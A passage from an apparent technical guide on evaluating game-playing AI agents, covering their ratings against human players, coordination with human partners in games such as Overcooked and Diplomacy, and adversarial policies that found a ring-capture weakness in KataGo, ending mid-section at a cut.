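Leela Chess Zero performs much better at odds when games are fast. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates a rating of 2,909 for Leela at rook odds in blitz, but only 2,321 against the Jerusalem players, who had 90 minutes each. The post concludes that people play about 600 points better at the slower speed, compared with the usual estimate of 500. The extra 100 points is doubtful because the two groups of opponents differed greatly. The Jerusalem players averaged 2,166, and many were young and probably underrated. Against the titled players among them, Leela performed at 2,417, which would reduce the gap to about 490. The post estimates that an evenly matched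 opponent in slow games would be rated about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds.

In early 2026, the odds team offered a $300 prize to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the team added a second per move. Over more than 400 further games at this slower speed, only Jeffery Xiong managed even an equal score. He finished behind on his first day but eventually won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. His result shows that an elite blitz player can beat Leela at these odds, but it was the best run among many attempts, so it doesn't show how a typical grandmaster would do. Estimating that would require every participant's games, including those of players who gave up early.

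## Test the agent with live humans, as opponents and as partners

Three games against a champion leave a wide margin of error, and a head start makes the result hard to compare with an ordinary rating. An agent can play hundreds of games without a head start on a public ladder, a ranking on a game site that pairs players of similar strength and updates their ratings after every game. Its rating there comes directly from games against people rather than through a chain of other programs, but it still depends on who those people were and what they could learn about the agent.

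### Setting the rules before the first game

The agent should stay the same throughout the test, and the results should cover every account it used. Otherwise a developer could enter several equally strong versions and report only the luckiest one's rating.

An overall win rate means little without the opponents' ratings. An agent that wins 70% of its games against the best players and 90% against beginners could win anywhere from 70% to 90% overall, depending on who it played. One enthusiast may also play a fifth of the games, and 100 games against one person are weaker evidence about people in general than 100 games against 100 people.

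The time control also affects results, as it did in Leela's odds matches, so a blitz rating applies only to blitz. In a real-time game, an agent can gain an advantage from fast reactions alone. Developers can limit the agent's speed, or at least report it.

People often resign lost positions, so the agent doesn't have to finish the game. They also lose their connection or leave early. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count such games, and report how many there were.

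The remaining choice is whether people know they are facing a program, can study its earlier games and can play it again. A blind test works well for estimating the agent's ordinary strength, because people play it as they would play anyone. An open test lets them find a weakness and use it repeatedly, as people have done against KataGo.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid. Players capture territory, which produces armies, and try to take the cell holding the opponent's general, which wins the game. They see only their own cells and the cells next to them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the two-player version without human games. It started from random play, and the current network played both sides. They trained it for seven days on four graphics processors,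 then had it play on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026.

The same version played under two accounts for the whole period to collect games faster. It ran on a laptop and made one move per half-second turn, the game's pace for all players, though it typically chose a move in only 32 milliseconds. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%.

| Opponents | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
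|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Humans rated below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |
| Bots | 78 | 69 | 88.5% |

By the Elo formula, 69.6% corresponds to a lead of 144 points over the top group. One player, Mithraaaa, supplied 249 of the games, and another supplied 130. Leaving both out raises the overall win rate only to 84.6%, so their games don't distort it much.

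Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman based on four results. It ranked first in all ten of the site's weekly standings, and also when they recalculated everyone's ratings from the 173,776 ranked games of the period. It won well over half of its games in every rating group. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa by 189 games to 67 and shimatetsu by 32 to 18 (these totals include 15 games played after the two months).

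The weekly standings are the weakest of the four. The site estimates each player's skill as a mean μ with an uncertainty σ, and displays μ − 3σ. A player with a mean of 110 is shown as 107 if σ is 1, but as 98 if σ is 4. The uncertainty shrinks as a player plays more games, so an agent with more than a thousand games has an advantage over an equally strong person with fifty.

Recalculating the ratings removes only part of this advantage. Straka and colleagues started every player at 1500 and went through the games in order, moving a rating by at most K points per game. The agent finished between 137 and 156 points ahead of the next player, depending on K. They then resampled the days of the period to test how robust the lead was. Another player matched or passed the agent's rating in 0.3% of resamples with K = 10, 6% with K = 20 and 25% with K = 40.

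A high K makes ratings change a lot after each game, so someone can reach the top with a short winning streak. But a low K probably favours the agent, because a strong player with 50 games would still be rated well below their true level. Under a second rating system, OpenSkill, the agent had a 97.7% to 99.3% chance of being stronger than all 571 players with at least 100 games. That chance fell to between 65% and 72% when Straka and colleagues assumed that an inactive player's rating becomes less certain over time.

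The head-to-head records don't depend on such settings, and they are the best support for the claim. The result against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, implies a lead of about 180 points, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 230. The range for shimatetsu is about 0 to 200, so that record would be weak evidence by itself.

"Superhuman" here means that the agent wins more games than it loses against each of the best humans in one-on-one play at the ladder's normal speed. These players can still win individual games, and Mithraaaa won about one in four.

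People also had a fair chance to learn on the ladder, since every game is public and Mithraaaa played more than 200 times. Mithraaaa won 65 of 249 games during the two months and 2 of 7 afterwards, while shimatetsu won 17 of 42 and then 1 of 8. The later samples are tiny, but there is no sign in them that either player was catching up. Comparing each person's early and late games within the two months would be a better check, and anyone can do it from the published replays.

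In a random sample of 10,000 ranked games of at least 50 turns on this ladder, 38% ended in resignation. In chess, resignations may have contributed to a much stranger pair of ratings.

### One chess network with two ratings

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network without self-play, using positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish estimated the win probability after every legal move in each position, and the network learned to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest predicted win probability, without searching ahead. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots.

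A player rated 2895 should score 97% against a player rated 2299, so the two numbers can't both describe the network's strength on the same scale. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people tend to resign when they are clearly lost, while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. When several moves look like certain wins, it may switch between plans instead of completing one. Second, most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

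The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Stockfish, with the same thinking time it had for labelling the positions, was rated 2713 against bots. If the human and bot ratings were on one scale, the network would be 182 points stronger than the program it learned to imitate. Yet among bots, Stockfish is 414 points ahead of it. As for the first explanation, Ruoss and colleagues had already reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked more than 99% won. (The 2895 therefore belongs to the network with a little help.)

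Testing a reference program such as Stockfish against both groups could separate these explanations. If Stockfish also gained 600 points when it played people, the difference between the two groups' rating scales would explain the whole gap. If it gained only 300, something particular to the network would have to explain the rest. Ruoss and colleagues didn't make this comparison, because games against humans take so long that they tested only their largest network that way.

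They also claim grandmaster-level play only against human opponents, and say that people might find weaknesses by playing the network many times, since it is deterministic. To make this harder, they added some randomness to its first five moves.

Later work sometimes mixes rating scales. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 next to ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which come from a separate list of games between engines. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess model that follows instructions about style, used yet another scale, rating each program by 1,000 games against Stockfish at a reduced strength of 2000. On that scale the smallest of the DeepMind networks reached 2403, while Ruoss and colleagues measured 2054 against bots on Lichess. A single opponent is also a poor basis for ranking other programs. Two of the models in *CHSM8*,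 rated 1890 and 1903, won their matches against two programs rated 2001 and 2021.

### People who come back

Both blind and open tests have been run in video games. AlphaStar was DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. In January 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first results, ten wins in ten games against two professionals. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, then won a live rematch against a newly trained version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. Because the version was different, his win doesn't show that he had learned to beat the earlier agents.

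DeepMind next entered AlphaStar on the official European ladder without telling its opponents. Scientific American reports that DeepMind limited AlphaStar's reaction speed to that of experienced players, and that the agent ranked in the top 0.5% after 27 days of training. After 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. They saw actions in the replays that would be extremely difficult for a person. DeepMind then changed its methods to keep the test blind.

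*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the game's three races. AlphaStar's training began from networks that had learned from human games, so it was not a pure self-play agent. The Register's *DeepMind's AI bot proves better than 99.8% of fleshy humans* (2019) judged it not quite good enough for the professional world championship. The test was designed to keep people from recognising the agent, so it did not show how they would have done after studying it.

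OpenAI made the opposite choice with OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. After the agent beat the world champions in a best-of-three match, OpenAI let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April 2019 to see whether creative play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, losing 42 to 29 different teams.

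OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins, but this barely affects the win rate. Even if people had abandoned half of the games, the agent would have won 98.8% of the rest. Of its 42 losses, only 29 can be a team's first win, so the other 13 were to teams that had already beaten it. Those teams may have found a reliable method or may just have been strong. An evaluator would need each team's full sequence of results to tell which.

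A third design gives people time to practise before any game counts. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this with DORA, a self-play agent for the board game Diplomacy. They invited several top players of a two-player version to play unlimited practice games against DORA. DORA then scored 87% over 26 official games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. That is good evidence of superhuman play under demanding conditions, but it doesn't rule out a weakness. Programs that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games against it.

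### A perfect score with itself

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt an agent that plays perfectly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show why a partner's mistakes can. In the competitive example, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative example, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

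Even a partner who makes no mistake can ruin the result. Imagine two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. They score 1 if both step to their own left or both to their own right, and 0 if they collide. If the agent steps left with probability p and the human with probability h, the average score is

p · h + (1 − p) · (1 − h)

When an agent plays with a copy of itself, h equals p. An agent that always steps left and one that always steps right therefore both score a perfect 1 in self-play, but they score 0 when paired with each other. If 90% of people step right, the first agent scores 0.1 with them and the second scores 0.9, a difference that doesn't show in their self-play scores. An agent that chooses at random scores only 0.5 with its copy, but it also scores 0.5 with everyone else, so it has the best guaranteed score despite having the worst self-play score.

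Stepping left is a convention, a habit that works only because the partner shares it. Which convention agents learn in self-play can depend on chance. An easy check is to repeat the training with different random seeds and pair the resulting agents with one another, which researchers call cross-play. If there are many agents and about half learn to step left, they average 1 in self-play and about 0.5 in cross-play. A low cross-play score is a clear warning, but a high one is less informative because every agent might step left while people step right.

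People also adapt to the agent. If a person switches sides after the first collision, the pair scores in 19 out of 20 rounds, even though the agent has learned nothing. An evaluator should report the first rounds separately, because a total over many rounds partly measures how well the human adapts.

Agents have developed conventions of this kind in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Another copy of the agent responds to this hint correctly, but a person would take it as information about colours.

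### Overcooked with real partners

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. The five kitchen layouts present different difficulties, such as narrow spaces, or counters that prevent either cook from finishing a soup alone.

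The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play, a second with a population of other agents, and a third partly with a model trained to imitate people. They had only about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen. They used half to train that model and the other half to train a separate model that simulated a human in tests.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one kind of agent and had them play all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the other two.

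The differences were smaller with real people than with the simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated human couldn't do. A simulated partner is useful for finding coordination failures, but it may exaggerate how much they hurt performance.

Some of these failures were easy to recognise. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper pot, and it stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from there while the person was filling the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

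*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people, again in the ring-shaped kitchen. When the right move depended on the convention, the convention from pure self-play was the best match only 50% of the time. An agent trained with several deliberately different conventions scored higher than an expert human partner, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.045, with four agents in the comparison).

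A high team score doesn't prove good coordination, because a fast agent can deliver enough on its own to make up for getting in its partner's way. Suppose a person alone delivers three soups, the agent alone delivers six, and together they deliver seven. That beats a pair of people who deliver five, but the person and the agent would have delivered nine if they had kept out of each other's way. An evaluator should therefore also measure what each partner can do alone. Carroll and colleagues raise the same doubt about mixed teams of people and AI in Dota, where the AI's individual skill may explain the good results.

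### Conventions among rivals

Conventions can matter even in a game with one winner. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously. An attack often needs support from another player's units, and the supporting order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so temporary allies have to guess each other's plans. The guarantee for perfect play in Go and chess doesn't extend to games with seven players.

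Bakhtin and colleagues again trained DORA from scratch by self-play for this version. They compared it with SearchBot, which combined search with learning from human games, and with an agent that started from networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3% on average.

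| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (two separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA does somewhat worse than average among SearchBots, while SearchBot can barely compete among DORAs. Two DORAs that differ only in their random seed also fail with each other. A ranking by strength can't explain these results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run settles into its own conventions, under which outsiders can't compete. Starting training from human play leads to conventions that work much better among human-like players.

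DORA still had some skill against unfamiliar players. Against six copies of DipNet, it scored 22.8%, well above an equal share of about 14%, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. DipNet is a weaker agent that imitates human play. All these opponents were programs, so the table is only indirect evidence about play with people.

The obvious remedy is to keep the agent close to human play while it improves. One way is to subtract a penalty from its expected score:

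expected score − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the corridor, suppose people step right 90% of the time and λ is 0.1. If both copies of the agent always step right, each gets 1 − 0.1 × 0.105, or about 0.99. If both copies always step left, each gets 1 − 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.77. The penalty therefore makes the human convention score higher, even though both conventions give a perfect self-play score without it.

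If both copies already step left, the penalty may not be enough to make them switch, because the first one to switch would cause a collision. Starting from the human policy avoids this problem.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) tested this approach with people. Four agents, including DORA and two agents with the human penalty, called Diplodocus, played 50 games each in a tournament with 62 human participants. Both Diplodocus agents had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, a group that included 44 of the humans.

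Meta's Cicero (2022) extended the remedy to ordinary Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. It combined planning of this kind with a language model trained on human players' conversations. Over 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, it scored 25.8% on average, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The whole system worked with people, but no version without human data played in those games, so the result doesn't measure how much that data contributed.

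### New partners in new places

Carroll and colleagues mention training a single agent to work in any kitchen as another possible remedy, one that needs no human data. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, which may have encouraged very specific habits. A single agent might have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

Later work partly supports this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues (2025) trained one self-play agent across many computer-generated kitchens and found that it also coordinated better with people it had never met. But Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show that conventions can survive this variety. In one, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there, much like the corridor game on a larger map. The agent trained by self-play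 across many maps coped well with new goal locations but did worse with a new partner.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both. They trained a population of self-play agents across many environments, including early and half-trained versions to represent less skilled partners. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them and to predict the next state of the game, which requires some prediction of the partner's next move. With a new partner and new goals, the new agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained by self-play across maps.

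Zhang and colleagues tested the new agent with 73 participants in two of the original *Overcooked* kitchens. Each participant played with six agents in random order for 200 time steps per game. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. None of the six was an ordinary self-play agent trained in a single kitchen, so the study doesn't repeat Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

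The two studies also assigned participants to agents differently. When each person meets every agent, differences between people largely cancel out, but practice with one agent may help them with the next. Randomizing the order spreads this benefit evenly across the agents. Having each person meet only one agent, as in Carroll and colleagues' study, avoids this carry-over but requires more people for the same precision.

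Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with a wider range of partners often fails to prepare agents for unseen ones. Their method blocks some of the game's states during training so the agent meets many kinds of imperfect play, and they report better results with people too. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead encourage agents to direct their attention to the same noticeable objects. In the corridor, this would be like painting a bright arrow on the floor to give strangers a reason to choose the same side. They report that their method improves coordination with unknown partners.

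Training partners that vary in other ways may still all share a goal that people don't have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an example from an *Overcooked* kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice. An agent had trained with many partners who all made onion soup, each in a different way. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. Judged by the official score, the person's plan would be the mistake, so an evaluator checking whether the agent is helpful has to ask people what they were trying to do.

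## Search for inputs that make a strong agent fail

An agent can win hundreds of games against people and still have a serious weakness that none of those games exposed. As in training, a type of position that never comes up doesn't affect the average result, however badly the agent would play it. Even a type that comes up in one game in 1,000 has a 67% chance of never appearing in a 400-game test.

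An opponent who knows about the family can steer almost every game into it. The evaluator therefore also needs the agent's worst result against any opponent. If u(σ, τ) is again the agent's result against opponent τ, and V the result of perfect play, the agent's exploitability is

V − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the players alternate colours, V is 0.5. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to find the agent's worst opponent exactly, but any opponent that beats the agent sets a lower limit on its exploitability. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against the agent, the exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

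### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversarial policy that beat KataGo. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make one particular opponent fail, whether or not it plays well in general. The target was the strongest KataGo network of the time, a convolutional network with 40 blocks.

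The attacker had "gray-box" access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output but couldn't see the weights. KataGo's network stayed frozen, so it didn't learn from its losses. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The training resembled self-play, with two main changes. The attacker played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own turns, since KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. In its search, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy. This takes little compute but underestimates KataGo's strength because it ignores KataGo's search.

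An attacker with random weights would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early KataGo networks that played without search. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%, they moved it to a stronger network or a deeper search. The search eventually reached 131,072 visits per move.

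Their first attacker found a rather cheap trick. It got KataGo to pass too early, at a moment when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, but none once KataGo used 32 or more visits. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the whole procedure. The second attacker found a much deeper weakness, which also worked with the passing rule removed:

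| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout. Its win rate when KataGo searched 10 million positions has a 95% range of about 58% to 84%, so it probably still won more often than not. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

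The preprint *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that this network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. The estimate comes from a chain of games between programs, anchored to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals, and it assumes ratings are transitive. The attacker's results contradict that assumption, but the estimated margin is large. At 512 visits, KataGo is put more than 600 points above the top human, and most of the tests used far more search.

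### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones form a group and are captured together. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. Counting liberties is one of the first things a beginner learns.

The attacker starts with a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker gradually builds a looser wall around the ring, then fills the ring's liberties, which are the empty points next to its stones. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending the ring until it is too late to save it. The attacker then captures the whole ring, and KataGo usually loses the game.

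A Go expert on the team analyzed one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker began its outer wall at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games the attacker won, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

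Wu proposes a cause in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network has to count a long group's liberties by passing information between neighbouring stones, layer by layer. Each stone can add its own liberties to the total from one side and pass the sum to the other. This works if the group is a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the total comes back to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with fifteen.

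A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Self-play provided few examples to learn it from, since large rings of this kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games by Wu's estimate. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the failure comes from combining a convolutional network with scarce data.

Small edits to board positions give the best evidence that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. The edit didn't change the best moves, which player was ahead, or the fate of any group, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. Wu reports that the mistake also disappears when the inner group stays surrounded and only the link in the ring is broken, so a general difficulty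 with surrounded groups is unlikely to explain the mistake.

The evidence that convolution causes the mistake is weaker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go agent with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. It won two of three games against professionals. After some extra training, a version of the attacker beat it in 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. Convolution may make the mistake more likely, but it isn't necessary. The scarcity of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause for both kinds of network. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is therefore no reason to skip this test.

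Deeper search helps KataGo in some of these positions. Wang and colleagues' expert picked ten where KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits. With 50,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 visits, it did so in eight. But an attacker that trains against deeper searches learns to set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, even a billion visits led to a losing move every time.

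### A novice beats the attacker

The attacker is still a weak Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The team also put the attacker on the public server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo is far stronger than professionals, professionals are far stronger than novices, and a novice beats the attacker, so the results form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture has few cycles near the top, which leaves room for this one, but only a deliberate search found it. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and teacher since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness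 before.

The one flaw in the comparison with people is that the attacker's search still predicted that its human opponents would reply like KataGo. A better model of people might have improved its results, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, because the attacker also did worse against KataGo networks it hadn't trained on.

The attack transferred a little to other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that the team considered superhuman. A novice-level player should win practically none of these games, and the attacker won some even though it was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponents'. Wu tested both programs by hand and found that they misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did, so an attacker trained directly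 against either would probably do much better.

### People reproduce the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program made by someone outside the team and the strongest one available on KGS at the time. He won 14 of 15 games, according to both the preprint and *Human games*. *Human games* adds that Pelrine also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

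Pelrine's 14 wins out of 15 give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to almost 100% for his win rate, so even the low end is a clear advantage. He also won after giving KataGo three, five and nine extra stones. Giving any competent opponent nine stones is normally hopeless, but KataGo's early lead makes no difference if it later loses a group covering a large part of the board.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the method against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, another open-source program. This matters because Pelrine is only one player, and he helped discover the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that an expert could also copy later attacks by hand, including attacks on KataGo networks trained on ring positions.

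The attacker's win rate alone doesn't rule out that it relied on an exact arrangement of stones that no person would recognise. Pelrine reproduced the attack in his own games, which showed that the weakness is a general pattern that a person can learn and apply to a different program.

### Does KataGo still count as superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that an agent isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it reliably. One commenter called the title misleading because a program had found the winning strategy, using roughly 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The post's author compared this to chess preparation. Someone who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of his favourite opening and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter thought the case would be borderline if the computer had queried a perfect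 simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

The two sides mostly agree about the games but disagree about which opponents should count. If a superhuman agent has to beat experts who have studied its weaknesses, Pelrine's 14 wins are strong evidence that the networks of the time were not superhuman.

Champions who play ordinary Go against a superhuman agent should lose even games and need a head start to compete, and the evidence supports this. Son reports that Shin Jin-seo said before his 2026 series against KataGo that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He then needed two extra stones to win two games out of three. Commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with three extra stones.

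Shin had prepared for months. Pelrine is a much weaker player, but he had a specific weakness to target, which probably explains his results better than the amount of preparation does. However, they played different versions of KataGo, and Shin's version came after several years of training that included ring positions. Shin's series therefore doesn't show whether the old method still works.

The attacker and Pelrine started from an ordinary opening position and made only legal moves, so an opponent who wants to win can create the position that exposes the weakness on purpose. The games can still be called contrived, because the weakness seems to affect ordinary play only rarely. Wu estimates that it matters in fewer than one game in 1,000, and he adds that a notable ring appears in top professional games only once every few years. The weakness is therefore a minor problem for someone who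 uses KataGo to review normal games.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to KataGo. A champion who lost this way would watch for rings in the next game, but a frozen network can lose the same way 14 times. Nobody can train an attacker through a million games against a frozen copy of Shin, so nobody knows what such a search would find. An evaluator still has to test the frozen network, because people will play against it.

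Calling an agent "superhuman" is accurate if the conditions are stated. The 2022 version of KataGo was superhuman against people who played ordinary Go, but not against an expert who knew about its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Running the search

Before looking for failures, the evaluator should decide what the attacker can see, how much computation it can use and how deeply the agent searches. It is better to test several search depths than one, and they should include the setting people use. A simple program playing random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but no simple program of this kind worked well once KataGo used four visits.

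The computation limit can change the conclusion completely. These are results for successive versions of Wang and colleagues' second attacker against KataGo with 4,096 visits and early passes blocked:

| Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

After 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the attacker still won almost no games at this setting, so an evaluator who stopped there would have found no effective attack. The report should therefore describe a failed search as "no attack found with this access and this much computation".

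Methods that need less compute can come first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations where an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Such a situation is weaker evidence than an opponent that beats the agent, because the agent might never get into it. For example, Wang and colleagues built a board by hand that looks nothing like a real game. Black has a simple, guaranteed win on it, yet KataGo lost 40% of its games as Black against a copy of itself.

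When the search finds an attack, the evaluator should check that the attacker isn't simply a stronger player. The attacker should lose to some ordinary opponent that the agent beats, as Wang and colleagues' attacker lost to a novice. The evaluator should also measure the final win rate in new games, because the attacker that scored best among many versions has often been lucky. Blocking the weakness and searching again is also worthwhile, since Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

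Next, a strong player should study the attack and try it without a computer in a preset number of games. It helps to record how often the agent makes the mistake as well as how often it loses. For Pelrine, that would be 15 successful captures and 14 wins in 15 games.

The search needs an extra rule if the agent is supposed to cooperate, because an attacker playing as its partner can ruin the shared score just by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in a coin-collecting game, every agent scored zero with an ordinary attacker because the attacker never collected a coin. The paper therefore limits the attacker to behaviour that would be sensible with some partner. In *Overcooked*, this restricted search found an agent that assumed both cooks would move around each other clockwise, a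 convention that could easily fail with a person.

Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness that cover most of what the final report should say. The first is whether an opponent can make the agent commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The second is how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and the third is how well the agent can overcome the attack by searching more. The 2022 KataGo network made such blunders. An attacker trained with 7.6% as much computation beat it 94% of the time, and the network still lost most games when it used 10 million visits per move.

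These results belong next to the agent's rating, because a high rating does little to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both for agents in a two-player fighting game. It trained an attacker against the highest-rated agent from each training method. Each agent eventually lost more than half of its games against its attacker, and people could beat the agents fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing their low kicks well.

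## Retrain on a wider range of positions and test again

Once tests show which positions an agent misjudges, its developer can add similar positions to its training. An evaluator then has to find out whether the retrained agent has learned something general or only how to handle the positions it practised.

### How the repair works

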